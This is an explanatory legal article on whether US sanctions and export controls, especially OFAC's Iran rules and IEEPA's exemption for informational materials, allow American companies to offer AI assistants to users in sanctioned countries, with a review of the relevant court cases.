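# How sanctions and export controls should treat access to AI assistants in sanctioned countries

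## How US sanctions and export controls reach an AI assistant

Economic sanctions are legal limits on dealings with a country, organization or person, which a government imposes to change the target's conduct or to deny it money and goods. Export controls limit which goods, software and technical knowledge can be sent abroad, mostly because of their military uses. The United States has large programs of both, and it wrote most of the rules with oil, bank transfers, machine parts and weapons in mind. AI assistants, programs such as ChatGPT or Claude that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language, are hard to classify under these rules. When a computer in Virginia answers a question from someone in Tehran, an American company may have shared information, performed a service or exported a technology, and the legal result is different in each case.

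### Why US law governs most access

American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run most of the frontier models, the most capable available at a given time. That alone brings their users abroad within reach of US sanctions. The central ban on Iran is section 560.204 of the *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (eCFR, 2012), which forbids the supply of goods, technology or services to Iran "from the United States, or by a United States person, wherever located". Meeting either condition triggers the ban. A US person is any citizen or permanent resident, anyone physically in the country, and any company organized under US law, including its foreign branches.

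An American company cannot escape US sanctions by moving its servers to Frankfurt. A French company that computes its answers in Oregon may also be subject to them, because it may count as supplying those answers from the United States. The Iran rules also bar foreign subsidiaries that a US person owns or controls from knowingly doing what the parent could not do. A Chinese company that serves its own model from Chinese data centers is largely outside these sanctions, although Washington can still threaten foreign firms with secondary sanctions, such as the loss of access to US banks.

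### Sanctions and the places they cover

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) writes and enforces the sanctions rules. Its authority comes mainly from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets the president regulate or forbid a wide range of foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2024) traces the statute to the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. Congress wrote the 1917 act for the First World War, extended it to peacetime emergencies in the 1930s, and later passed IEEPA to limit that power. Presidents have still used IEEPA often. By January 2024 they had declared 69 emergencies under it, and 39 were still in effect, including the one over Iran declared in 1979. In 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed the statute by holding that it does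 not authorize tariffs, as the law firm Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update August 24 2026* (2026) notes. OFAC continued to impose sanctions after the ruling, and its *Iran-related Designations* (2026) added new Iranian targets on November 23.

The embargo on Cuba has a different legal basis. It predates IEEPA and still rests on the Trading with the Enemy Act, through the Cuban Assets Control Regulations. In 2026 the government added Executive Order 14404 and then, in late September, a separate set of Cuba Sanctions Regulations. OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) treats both sets of regulations as in force, and in November OFAC used it to assure US persons that they may continue activity the regulations authorize. The September notice, which Mr. Sanctions' *September 29, 2026* (2026) reprints, also removed more than 100 subparts from OFAC's rulebook, so section numbers in older sources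 may be out of date.

Comprehensive sanctions forbid nearly all dealings with a whole country or region, whereas most US sanctions apply only to named persons or certain industries. As of late 2026, the places under comprehensive sanctions are Iran, Cuba, North Korea and parts of Ukraine under Russian occupation (Crimea and the self-declared Donetsk and Luhansk "people's republics"). Gibson Dunn's *International Trade 2025 Year-End Update* (2026), a law firm's annual review, gives the same list. Syria was removed in 2025. The US has heavy sanctions on Russian banks and oil companies, but neither Russia nor China is under comprehensive sanctions, so a chatbot company that turns away users in Moscow or Shanghai must have another reason.

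A blocked person is a person or organization whose property US persons must freeze and with whom they may not deal. OFAC publishes names in its Specially Designated Nationals List, and in 2025 it added nearly a thousand people, entities, ships and aircraft with ties to Iran, by Gibson Dunn's count. Blocking also covers any entity that blocked persons together own at 50 percent or more, and the whole Government of Iran, even if they are not on the list. The Iran rules define that government to include its agencies, the companies it owns or controls, and anyone acting on its behalf, to the extent that they do so. The ban covers services as well as money, so offering a service for free does not exempt it.

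### Licenses, strict liability and penalties

A company that wants to do something the rules forbid needs a license. A general license is a published permission that anyone who meets its terms may use without applying. Section 560.540 of the Iran rules, for instance, permits certain internet communication services and software. A specific license permits one applicant to carry out stated transactions.

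Both routes narrowed for Iran in the second half of 2026. In August, OFAC's *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026) suspended five general licenses, including those for academic exchanges and personal remittances, and gave people relying on them until September 8 to wind down. It did not suspend section 560.540. On September 10, OFAC's *Iran-related and Counter Terrorism Designations; Licensing Policy Update under Operation Economic Outcast* (2026) set a presumption of denial for all specific licenses for Iran, with exceptions for cases where the law requires a license and for circumstances such as a risk to life, limb or environmental safety. An AI company whose chat service fits no general license would have little chance of getting a specific one.

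Civil liability under IEEPA is strict, so OFAC can fine a company that broke the rules without knowing it. The penalty section, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, requires a willful act only for criminal penalties, which can reach $1 million and 20 years in prison. The standard is softer for indirect supply. When a service goes to someone in a third country, section 560.204 applies if the supplier knew or had reason to know that it was meant for Iran.

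The maximum civil penalty under IEEPA is the greater of a fixed sum and twice the value of the transaction. OFAC set the fixed sum at $377,700 in the Federal Register (2025), and it still stands. Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026) explains that agencies normally raise such figures each January, but the government shutdown of autumn 2025 left them without the price index they needed. For violations under the Trading with the Enemy Act, which include violations of the older Cuba rules, the figure is $111,308. Since 2024, the time limit for bringing a case under IEEPA has been ten years.

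Twice the price of a $20 subscription is only $40, so the fixed sum of $377,700 sets the maximum penalty, at almost 19,000 times what the customer paid. That maximum applies to each violation, so a thousand violations could in theory expose a company to $377.7 million. OFAC usually starts from a far lower figure. If a violation is not egregious and the company reports it, the base penalty is half the value of the transaction, here $10. If the company does not report it, OFAC uses a schedule of amounts that ends at $377,700. OFAC starts from the statutory maximum only in egregious cases that the company did not report, and from half the maximum in egregious cases that it did. It is hard to predict how OFAC would divide months of chat into separate violations.

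Providing services can lead to large penalties. In September 2026 an individual agreed to pay $1,427,230 in a case about management advice to a leading Iranian software company. OFAC classed the case as egregious. The individual had also received Iranian dividends and acquired property in Iran, so the case is a poor guide to the likely penalty for providing a free chat account.

EU and UK sanctions rely on lists of named persons and bans on particular goods and industries, and neither puts everyone in Iran under a US-style embargo. The EU has no embargo on Cuba and forbids its own companies to comply with the US one. EU regulations commonly excuse a company that did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that it was breaking them, while the UK has applied strict civil liability since 2022. Enforcement is tightening in both the EU and the UK. Gibson Dunn describes closer alignment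 of penalties among EU states, a new British enforcement body, and the return in September 2025 of EU and UK sanctions on Iran that had been suspended for a decade. Even so, a European company with no American owner, staff or servers could ordinarily let an unlisted student in Tehran use its chatbot without a sanctions license.

### Export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the US Commerce Department, runs the other regime, export controls. It works under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods, software and technology, including "dual-use" items with both civilian and military applications. Unlike sanctions, which focus on the other party to a deal, export controls apply to the item itself, so a controlled chip generally remains under control when a dealer in Dubai resells it. Whether an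 exporter needs a license depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

ECRA's civil fines are similar in size to IEEPA's, and its text in Counsel Stack, a legal database, shows that it covers people who cause or aid a violation as well as those who commit one. A license under the Iran sanctions rules does not exempt anyone from other laws, so an export to Iran that OFAC allows can still need permission from Commerce. Lawyers disagree about whether using a model over the internet counts as an export under the EAR, and a US government order to Anthropic in June 2026 made that question urgent.

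### What the company delivers

Most people use frontier models through hosted access, in which the model stays on the company's computers and the user sends requests over the internet. The simplest form is a chat page or app, where the user types a message and receives only the text of the reply. The company can see the account, its apparent location and the conversation, and it can cut the user off, even partway through a reply.

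A programming interface, or API, gives other software access to the same hosted model. The customer receives a key that identifies its account, usually pays by the amount of text the model processes, and builds the model into its own product. The people who read the answers may be the customer's customers, with whom the AI company has no direct dealings.

An agent is a model with tools that let it open files, run commands and search the web. It chooses each step based on the result of the last one, and sometimes works for hours. The user gets finished work, such as a repaired program or a completed form, as well as text. The commands may run on the company's machines or on the user's.

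The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download the weights and run a copy. After that single transfer, the developer does no further work for the user, cannot see what the user does with the model, and cannot take it back. A rule about transferring software applies easily to a download, but it is much less clear whether it applies to a chat session, in which no software moves.

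### Five users and three classifications

Suppose that five people in Iran want to use a frontier model from an American company.

| User | What the company delivers | Payment | What sets the case apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student learning chemistry | Hosted chat | None | A private person asks for textbook knowledge |
| A journalist translating and checking a document | Hosted chat | None, or a subscription | The user supplies the text and the model reworks it |
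| A start-up building a product | API | By use | Money changes hands, and the end users are strangers to the AI company |
| A ministry employee drafting papers at work | Hosted chat | None, or a subscription | The user acts for a blocked government |
| A user whose agent searches software for security flaws | Agent | Usually paid | The result can help to repair a system or to break into it |

Small differences in the facts would change how the law treats these people. The ministry employee counts as the Government of Iran only while acting for it, so the law treats drafting a regulation at the office differently from helping a child with homework at home, even on the same account. The start-up also counts as part of the government if the state owns half of it. The company often cannot tell which facts apply, because the student and the ministry employee may both appear to it as free accounts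 with an Iranian internet address.

What the company may lawfully do depends on how the law classifies the thing it provides:

- If the answers are information, IEEPA's exemption for informational materials puts them beyond the president's sanctions power, and the company needs no sanctions license, whether or not it charges and whoever the reader is.
- If access is a service, section 560.204 forbids it unless a general or specific license applies, and a company that misjudges this faces strict liability.
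- If access is a controlled capability, BIS may require an export license for it, potentially for users in many countries that are under no embargo.

More than one of these classifications can apply to a single session, which might include an explanation of acids, an edited letter and a working attack on a web server. The classifications also interact, because the Iran rules exclude from "informational materials" certain items under export controls that serve nonproliferation or antiterrorism policy. If Commerce controlled a model's output on those grounds, that could weaken a claim that the same output is exempt information.

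## The exemption for information and informational materials

An AI company that classifies its answers as information is relying on the Berman Amendment, a short provision that Congress added to sanctions law in 1988 and widened in 1994. Its sponsor was Howard Berman, a California congressman. Courts have applied the exemption broadly in some cases and narrowly in others, and much of the disagreement concerns works that do not yet exist when the parties make their deal.

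### From seized magazines to the 1988 amendment

For decades, US embargoes covered books and films. In 1968 a federal appeals court upheld a ban on publications from China, North Korea and North Vietnam, reasoning that it restricted speech only incidentally because its purpose was to keep dollars from hostile countries. The Cuba rules let Americans import publications commercially, but only if they paid into blocked accounts in the United States. In practice this was also a ban, as Judge Scirica noted in *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), an appeals court opinion that reviews the history.

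IEEPA, as Congress passed it in 1977, protected personal letters and telephone calls that transferred nothing of value, but it had no exception for publications. The House committee had deleted an exception for news gathering as redundant, because the news media themselves maintained that the First Amendment fully protected them. The Brennan Center for Justice (2020), a legal institute that campaigns against the overuse of emergency powers, recounts this in a court brief opposing sanctions on the International Criminal Court.

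In the 1980s the government seized several shipments of magazines and books from embargoed countries. According to Judge Graber's opinion in *Kalantari v. NITV, Inc.* (2003), these seizures and the payment rules for Cuban material led to the 1988 amendment. The American Bar Association had already called for an end to import bans on ideas and information that the First Amendment protects. A House committee cited that principle with approval and also applied it to exports. Congress put identical wording into IEEPA and the Trading with the Enemy Act, so court decisions about Cuba also matter for Iran.

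OFAC rewrote its regulations in February 1989 and read the new exemption narrowly. Its definition covered only information "recorded in tangible form", which left out broadcasts and other telecommunications. OFAC also kept its power over unfinished works and changes to existing ones. Two lawsuits soon tested these limits, with opposite results.

### Cuban paintings and the Pan American Games

In May 1989 customs agents searched the Miami home and office of Ramon Cernuda, an officer of a museum that had auctioned Cuban art, and took about 200 paintings. The government argued that an original painting is aesthetic and therefore not informational. In *Cernuda v. Heavey* (1989), Judge Ryskamp disagreed, citing Picasso's "Guernica" and a buyer who had burned a painting from one of the museum's auctions in protest against "Marxist-Leninist propaganda". He reasoned that if the art was propaganda,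 it conveyed information, however skewed.

Ryskamp held that Congress had written the exemption to keep the embargo from violating the First Amendment, and that original paintings fell within it. He accepted that courts owe OFAC great deference but found its reading of the exemption unreasonable. In a footnote, he wrote that the amendment "totally exempts" the import of ideas and information that the First Amendment protects. The case did not require so broad a statement, so later courts have been free to ignore it.

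The broadcaster ABC agreed to pay $8.7 million for exclusive live rights to the 1991 Pan American Games in Havana, and three quarters of the money was to go to the Cuban organizer. OFAC refused to license the deal on those terms. It offered to allow the deal if the payments went into a blocked account, and said ABC could import videotapes of the games if it did not fund their production.

Judge Sprizzo ruled for the government in *Capital Cities/ABC, Inc. v. Brady* (1990). He found that "informational materials" could mean physical objects or could include ideas and observations, and that Congress had left no record of which it meant. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so he accepted OFAC's. ABC objected that it made little sense to allow royalties to Cuba for existing works but not for future ones.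 Sprizzo replied that OFAC could rationally conclude that paying for something not yet produced carried a greater risk of helping a hostile government.

### What Congress changed in 1994

Berman responded with a much broader bill. As he introduced it in April 1993, the *Free Trade in Ideas Act of 1993* named telephone conversations and data communications as protected information. It also covered material "to be created subsequent to or pursuant to a transaction" and would have curbed export controls on information.

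Congress passed a shorter version of the bill in 1994. It added the word "information" before "informational materials", the phrase "regardless of format or medium of transmission", and a few more examples. These changes overrode OFAC's exclusion of broadcasts and other intangible material. The final text dropped the language about future works and is subject to certain export controls that the bill would have limited. Section 525 of the act, reproduced in *H.R. Conf. Rep. 103-482* (1994), also expressed the nonbinding view that presidents should not restrict exchanges for informational or educational purposes.

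Both sides can cite the conference report, in which House and Senate negotiators explained the new amendment. The negotiators complained that the Treasury had read the 1988 text too restrictively, but they described the amendment as "only intended to address some of those restrictive interpretations". Another passage, which the Brennan Center for Justice relies on, supports a wide reading because it describes an intent to help the flow of electronic information, for which people must normally make their arrangements "in advance of the information's creation". That intent is hard to reconcile with a rule that protects only finished works, but the passage is in the report and not in the statute.

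### The operative words

The current text, in section 1702(b)(3) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, denies the president authority "to regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly", the import or export of "any information or informational materials", "whether commercial or otherwise" and regardless of format. The examples include publications, films, artworks and news wire feeds. Congress introduced them with "including but not limited to", so a medium that nobody had thought of in 1994 can still qualify.

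The court decided *Kalantari* on the phrase "whether commercial or otherwise". Masood Kalantari, a promoter in California, had bought the North American rights to three Iranian films. He paid a $10,000 deposit and promised half the net profits for two of them, and paid about $13,000 in installments for the third. He sued a Persian-language television station for showing the films without permission. The station argued that the embargo made his contracts void, so he had no copyright to enforce.

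A trial judge agreed with the station, but the appeals court for the western states reversed. Judge Graber reasoned that "commercial" describes the import itself and means trade for profit, so an American may pay an Iranian for a film. Buying the copyright was also lawful, because it was an ordinary part of importing and copyrighting the films and OFAC had not excluded it. She noted that OFAC had banned royalty payments to Iran in April 1999 and dropped the ban that November. The films were complete when Kalantari bought the rights, so the court did not need to decide whether OFAC could lawfully exclude unfinished works.

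The main test of the phrase "directly or indirectly" came in 2020, when President Trump used IEEPA against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. The Commerce Department prohibited companies from carrying out five kinds of business transactions for the app. The prohibition due to take effect on the night of September 27 would have stopped new downloads and updates. The Justice Department argued that the measures regulated only dealings between businesses, not users' speech.

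Judge Carl Nichols blocked that prohibition hours before it was due to take effect. He wrote that its purpose and effect was to "limit, and ultimately reduce to zero, the number of U.S. users" who could comment on the platform (quoted in Treasury & Risk, *In 11th Hour Why a DC Judge Sided With TikTok Against Trump*, 2020). It therefore regulated informational materials at least indirectly. According to the law firm O'Melveny, he also found that the ban probably violated IEEPA's separate protection for personal communications.

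Three TikTok creators, led by the comedian Douglas Marland, sued in Philadelphia, and on October 30 Judge Wendy Beetlestone blocked the prohibitions due to take effect in November. In her view, the government's reading ignored "Congress's deliberate insertion of the word 'indirectly'", as quoted in ASIL Insights (2021), a series from the American Society of International Law. In the December opinion in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), Nichols blocked the remaining prohibitions.

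These decisions make it harder for the government to cut off a flow of information by forbidding the hosting, payments or app-store listings that support it. But they are only preliminary injunctions from trial courts, which depend largely on who is likely to win. The government appealed, but President Biden revoked the order in June 2021 before any appeals court ruled on it. The exemption also binds only the president, so it did not prevent Congress from passing a law against TikTok in 2024.

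The protection for exports is narrower than the protection for imports. It excludes exports subject to national security controls under the Export Administration Act of 1979, the predecessor of ECRA, and exports subject to that act's foreign policy controls, to the extent that those controls promote nonproliferation or antiterrorism policy. It also excludes acts that the espionage laws forbid. These limits could apply to a technical file sent to Tehran, but not to a Cuban documentary imported into Miami. Outside these exceptions, the president cannot waive the exemption. The Brennan Center for Justice contrasts it with IEEPA's protection for humanitarian donations, which the president can waive.

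### OFAC's "fully created" test

The narrow reading that OFAC adopted in 1989 survives in section 560.210(c) of the Iran rules, which FindLaw reproduces as of January 2025. The section repeats the statutory exemption and then withholds it from three kinds of transaction:

- those related to works "not fully created and in existence at the date of the transactions";
- the "substantive or artistic alteration or enhancement" of existing works;
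- marketing and business consulting services.

OFAC gives examples of what the exemption does not allow: an American may not pay an advance for an unfinished work, help produce it, or pay royalties on improvements that Americans have made to it. Under the exemption alone, a New York publisher could buy a finished novel from a writer in Tehran and print it, but could not commission a sequel or work with the writer on a better ending. The rule makes one exception, for prepaid subscriptions to widely circulated magazines and other periodicals, even though subscribers pay for issues that have not been written yet.

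The exemption does not cover transactions incident to exporting software that is subject to the EAR. It also excludes equipment for transmitting data and the sale of network capacity. A company may therefore be free to send an article to Iran but still need permission to supply the program or connection that carries it.

The ban on "enhancement" set off a public dispute in 2003. In a letter of September 30 about manuscripts from Iran, OFAC told the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that publishes scientific journals, that reordering sentences, correcting grammar or replacing "inappropriate words" might produce a substantively enhanced work. OFAC treated such editing as exporting a service to Iran, so American editors would need a license for it. Without a license, they could publish only manuscripts that arrived ready to print.

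Publishers protested, and so did Berman, in a letter to the Treasury. On April 2, 2004, OFAC partly gave way. It accepted peer review as the IEEE practiced it, along with eight listed kinds of editing, such as correcting spelling and grammar. The IEEE said it was satisfied, but the American Historical Association (2004) pointed out that OFAC's letter covered only the IEEE's own procedures and still barred co-authorship, commissioning and any "collaborative interaction" with an author. Peter Givler, who directed the Association of American University Presses, objected that the Treasury had no authority to license publishing at all.

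OFAC changed its position again in July, when it told American newspapers that they could make an Iranian author's article "more cohesive, efficient, argumentative or effective" without substantively altering it. Within ten months, though the text of the regulation had stayed the same, OFAC's interpretation had gone from possibly forbidding editors to correct a comma to allowing them to strengthen an argument.

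The dispute largely ended on December 17, 2004, when OFAC issued a general license for publishing with Cuba, Iran and Sudan. It allowed Americans to commission written works, pay advances, collaborate with authors, make substantive edits, and add translations and illustrations. The law firm Reed Smith describes the license's limits in a briefing on Mondaq. The license did not apply if a sanctioned government was a party. It also excluded software development, information that needed an export license, and customized services, such as legal, design or consulting work, that were not an ordinary part of publishing.

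Publishers got nearly everything they wanted in practice, but by issuing a license OFAC maintained, contrary to Givler, that the activity needed one. OFAC can withdraw or suspend a general license, as it did with five for Iran in August 2026, whereas only Congress can repeal a statutory exemption. The license also left the "fully created" test in place for everything other than written publications.

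### A chemical database and the test in court

An appeals court considered the test in *Amirnazmi*. Ali Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer with US and Iranian citizenship, sold a program called ChemPlan. Part of it was a database, drawn from public information and his own analysis, that showed the steps in chemical reactions. The rest was a planning tool in which users entered their own figures to calculate production costs and test "what if" scenarios for different market conditions.

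In 1997 Iran's state-owned National Petrochemical Company agreed to pay $64,000 for a subscription, and the next year it bought an update for $18,000. A new agreement in 2008 set the fee at $270,000. Amirnazmi also offered to adapt the program to the company's needs and signed agreements with other Iranian firms about building chemical plants. A jury convicted him of violating IEEPA, making false statements and committing bank fraud, and the trial judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

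On appeal he argued that ChemPlan was exempt information and that OFAC had no right to narrow a statute Congress had written to restrain it. The court disagreed. Scirica gave most weight to the fact that in 1994 Congress, knowing of OFAC's 1989 rules, overrode the exclusion of intangible material but left the "fully created" test alone. He inferred that Congress accepted the test, and he deferred to OFAC under *Chevron*.

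He then restated the rule in terms that go beyond the regulation. OFAC may regulate materials made to suit a particular purchaser, but not those "widely circulated in a standardized format". A technician had testified that each ChemPlan package was "specifically tailored to the end user". That testimony and the program's ability to generate new scenarios from a customer's own data allowed a reasonable jury to find that ChemPlan did not fully exist when Amirnazmi sold it.

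Of the decided cases, this one is the closest to modern software, and it favors the government, but it has limits as a precedent. The jury returned a general verdict, so nobody knows whether the jurors found that ChemPlan was unfinished or that it was never informational material. The court did not hold that software is always outside the exemption, and it pointed to an OFAC rule under which some software can qualify. The facts were also unusually bad for the defendant. He had a state-owned customer and had told Iran's president that he wanted to transfer his expertise. When he called OFAC's hotline, he left out what the program could do, and the jury found that he had broken the law willfully. He did not challenge his IEEPA conviction under the First Amendment, so the court never decided whether the test satisfies it.

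### Where the decisions pull apart

The "fully created" test explains the results in much of the case law reasonably well, even in cases that never applied it. Cernuda's paintings and Kalantari's films were finished works, and their owners won. ABC wanted to pay for games that had not yet taken place, and Amirnazmi sold a product that the buyer could have tailored. Both lost.

The TikTok rulings do not fit OFAC's test, which limits the exemption to works that already exist on the day of a transaction. A video platform is valuable mainly for what its users have yet to post, and Nichols was concerned with people who would lose the ability to comment in the future. Under OFAC's test, much of what he set out to protect would have fallen outside the exemption. However, the TikTok plaintiffs were challenging the Commerce Department's prohibitions, not OFAC's regulation. A future court could therefore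 follow these rulings on indirect regulation and still apply OFAC's test to a sanctions case about Iran.

The judges also asked different questions. Ryskamp asked what Congress wanted to protect and found the answer in the First Amendment. Sprizzo and Scirica asked whether OFAC's reading was permissible, a much easier standard for the government to meet. That difference has mattered more since June 2024, when the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

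*Loper Bright* did not overturn earlier decisions that relied on *Chevron*, so *Amirnazmi* still binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. It does not bind those in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, and *Kalantari* left the question open there. A company that challenged the test in California could point out that the words "fully created" are not in the statute, and that the conferees' report shows they expected people to make arrangements before the information existed. The government would answer that Congress considered express protection for future works in 1993 and did not enact it. It could add that judges have long given the president latitude in foreign affairs, and that Sprizzo relied on that principle as well as *Chevron*. The challenge looks considerably stronger than it did in 2011, but its outcome is hard to predict.

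The direction of trade may also matter. *Cernuda*, *Capital Cities* and *Kalantari* were about imports, and the TikTok cases were mainly about what Americans could see and post at home. Only *Amirnazmi* concerned a sale to a sanctioned country. The difference should have little legal effect, because the statute protects imports and exports in the same sentence, apart from the exception for controlled exports. Judges may still find it easier to protect an American's access to a Cuban painting than an Iranian state company's access to an American program.

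### New disputes in 2025 and 2026

The exemption returned to public debate in May 2025, when President Trump announced a 100 percent tariff on foreign-made films. The statute lists films as an example of informational materials, and the Free Speech Center's *Tariffs and Other Governmental Controls on Foreign Films, Movies and Social Media* describes lawyers' doubts about whether the president could impose such a tariff. In 2026, the Supreme Court made the question moot under IEEPA by ruling that the statute authorizes no tariffs.

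The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), in force since April 2025, has more bearing on digital products. It uses IEEPA to restrict transfers of Americans' personal data to certain countries. Its definition of exempt material, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Information or informational materials*, covers only "expressive material" and excludes data that is "technical, functional, or otherwise non-expressive". The definition also repeats the "fully created" test, with two examples. A dataset that a seller compiles to a buyer's specifications is not exempt, because it does not exist at the date of the agreement. Linking existing databases for a fee is not exempt either, because it substantively alters the data.

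The definition applies only to that program, so it does not change the Iran rules. It is also open to challenge, because Congress wrote "any information" without the word "expressive", and its examples include news wire feeds, which are largely factual. Even so, the rule puts into a regulation for digital products the distinction Scirica drew between standardized and made-to-order material when considering the sale of a chemical database.

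## Whether an AI assistant's answers count as exempt information

As of December 2026, no court had decided whether the informational materials exemption covers what an AI assistant writes, and OFAC had published no guidance on the question. The nearest legal scholarship is about social media. *Information wants to be free (of sanctions)*, a 2012 law review note by Taylor, described American companies that blocked users in embargoed countries for fear of penalties. Yet during the Iranian protests of 2009, the State Department had asked Twitter to postpone maintenance to keep the service available. Taylor argued that the companies needed no license because Congress had already taken away the president's power over foreign access to such services. Taylor relied mainly on the statute and secondarily on the First Amendment, because courts prefer to avoid constitutional questions.

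Applied to an AI assistant, the argument has four steps:

1. An answer is text, an image or code.
2. Text, images and code are information or informational materials, whatever their format.
3. The president may not use IEEPA to restrict the export of such materials, directly or indirectly.
4. Cutting off the assistant stops the export of its answers, so sanctions may not require a company to cut it off.

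If every step holds, an American company needs no sanctions license to serve anyone in Iran, including the ministry employee.

### Text or work

An AI assistant's answers are text, but so is a lawyer's opinion letter, and the client who receives one pays for legal work. OFAC could likewise treat an assistant's answer as the result of a service, in which the company runs its computers at the user's request. OFAC drew a similar line in its 2004 publishing license, which excluded customized legal, design and consulting services.

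However, nearly all information reaches its readers through somebody's work, and OFAC has sometimes accepted this. TURBOFAC, a research database of sanctions rulings, describes a letter in which OFAC treated the broadcast of a sanctioned party's advertisement as exempt, although the customer was presumably paying only for the broadcaster's service. The letter is of limited help to an AI company because an assistant composes the message rather than transmitting one supplied by the customer, as a broadcaster does.

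### Answers that do not exist yet

The second step conflicts with OFAC's "fully created" test, because the answer does not exist until the model generates it in response to the user's question. The regulation, as FindLaw reproduces it, also withholds the exemption from services that "create, or assist in the creation of" information, which fairly describes what an assistant does. OFAC amended the section in September 2026, but according to TURBOFAC's *Latest Research System Updates* (2026), it did so to incorporate a separate executive order on Iran.

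Scirica's version of the test in *Amirnazmi*, which separates standardized material from material made for one purchaser, also makes it harder to treat an AI assistant's answers as exempt. An answer is written for one person and may depend on facts that only that person supplied, so it can look more like a consultant's report than a magazine.

A company could reply that each answer is a separate transaction, and that the text exists by the time the user receives it. This argument might work for a free account, where nobody buys anything in advance, but a subscriber pays for a month of answers that do not exist yet. Even on a free account, generating the text is a service of creating information, which the regulation separately excludes from the exemption.

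A more promising argument is that neither Congress nor OFAC has always required finished works. The statute lists news wire feeds among its examples, and a newspaper that subscribes to a feed is paying for reports of events that have not happened yet. OFAC's own rule makes an exception for prepaid magazine subscriptions. OFAC has also told Americans in letters that they may host a blocked person as a conference speaker without a license, and TURBOFAC notes that one of these letters cited the informational materials exemption. The speech usually does not exist yet when the organizer invites the speaker. But the letter also cited the travel exemption, so it is unclear how much OFAC relied on each.

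These examples weaken the objection about timing more than the objection about tailoring, because a magazine goes to every subscriber in the same form and a speaker addresses the whole room. A company could say that its assistant is also a standard product, offered to everyone on the same terms, and that no employee adapts it for a particular customer. That argument is fairly convincing for a question about acids, where thousands of students would get much the same explanation, but much less so when a user uploads a firm's accounts and asks how to cut costs. ChemPlan, the chemical planning program in *Amirnazmi*, also produced new results from a customer's own figures.

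A company could instead challenge the test itself, with some support from one of the TikTok rulings. In the December 2020 opinion in *TikTok Inc., et al. v. Donald J. Trump*, the government cited OFAC's rule to defend the ban on the app. Nichols replied that Treasury's interpretation "oversteps the plain meaning" of the statute because it treats every restriction on services such as marketing as lawful, regardless of purpose. He added that many restrictions on marketing are probably lawful. He did not strike down the rule or specifically object to its timing requirement. Still, such criticism from a judge is rare, and since *Loper Bright* judges no longer have to defer to OFAC's reading.

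### Aim or effect

The third step depends on what "indirectly" means, and the two TikTok judges disagreed. Beetlestone looked at the effects of the prohibitions, which would have stopped more than 100 million Americans from sharing material on the app. Her opinion in *Marland v. Trump* quotes the 1994 conference report, which explains that Congress chose "directly or indirectly" to give the exemption "a broad scope" and to help "activities incident to the flow of information". She accepted that a merely tangential burden on information would be lawful, but found that this burden was not tangential.

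In Nichols's view, a rule regulates information indirectly only if controlling information is one of its goals, and otherwise the burden is incidental. He relied on *Walsh v. Brady*, a 1991 appeals court decision about a businessman who wanted to travel to Cuba to buy political posters. The court upheld the travel restrictions because their stated goals were to deny Cuba hard currency and to make a political statement. Nichols said, for example, that the government might be able to close the *New York Times* for smuggling drugs alongside its newspapers, but could not use IEEPA to close the paper in order to stop the news, even by forbidding banks, ink suppliers or hosting companies to deal with it.

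The choice between these tests could decide a case about Iran. The embargo covers services of every kind, and the purpose of section 560.204 is not to control what Iranians read, so the loss of a chatbot is probably an incidental burden under Nichols's test. It probably is not under Beetlestone's test, because a chatbot exists mainly to produce text and images.

Oddly, the government's position under Nichols's test is strongest when it gives no reason specific to AI. If officials defended a cutoff by pointing to what the answers might teach Iranians, restricting information would become one of their aims, which would strengthen the company's case. The government might then have to rely on the statute's exception for controlled exports.

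### When the platform is the author

In September 2020 Nichols called TikTok a "medium of transmission" that was "inextricably bound up with" protected material and existed primarily to share it, in a passage quoted by Techdirt, a technology policy blog. The app carried videos that people had made, and the government did not dispute that those videos were informational materials. The parties would dispute whether an AI assistant's answers qualify. If the second step fails, the argument about indirect regulation cannot help the company, because it applies only to a medium that carries protected material.

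Being the author also helps the company, because it is then the exporter of the answers and can argue that the sanctions restrict its exports directly. In *Cernuda*, the Cuba embargo as a whole targeted the Cuban government's income, but OFAC still could not apply it to the paintings. If answers are informational materials in the same sense, the general purpose of the Iran embargo should not matter either. Nichols's hypothetical newspaper also creates the content it transmits, but it prints the same edition for all its readers, while an assistant writes each answer for one user.

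IEEPA's separate exemption for personal communications fits an assistant less well than a social network. It covers only communications that transfer nothing of value, and Nichols read that condition as covering value that passes between the people communicating, not money that a network earns from carrying their messages. With an assistant, the company is one of the parties communicating, so a subscription fee probably counts. A free account avoids that problem, but a court would still have to accept that a machine's reply is a "personal communication".

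### Whether model output is speech

Ryskamp read the exemption as covering everything the First Amendment protects, so a ruling that model output is protected speech would strengthen the second step. The First Amendment could also protect a company directly if the statute did not.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway in Florida considered whether a chatbot's output is speech, in a suit by a mother whose teenage son had killed himself after conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", according to a news account carried by MTSU, but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive it. Eric Goldman found this puzzling in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, because the company was not claiming to be the publisher of the words. The parties settled before any appeals court could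 review the ruling. In July 2026, Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* reported that the courts had still given no definitive guidance. OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defense in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, and the victim's widow contests that defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

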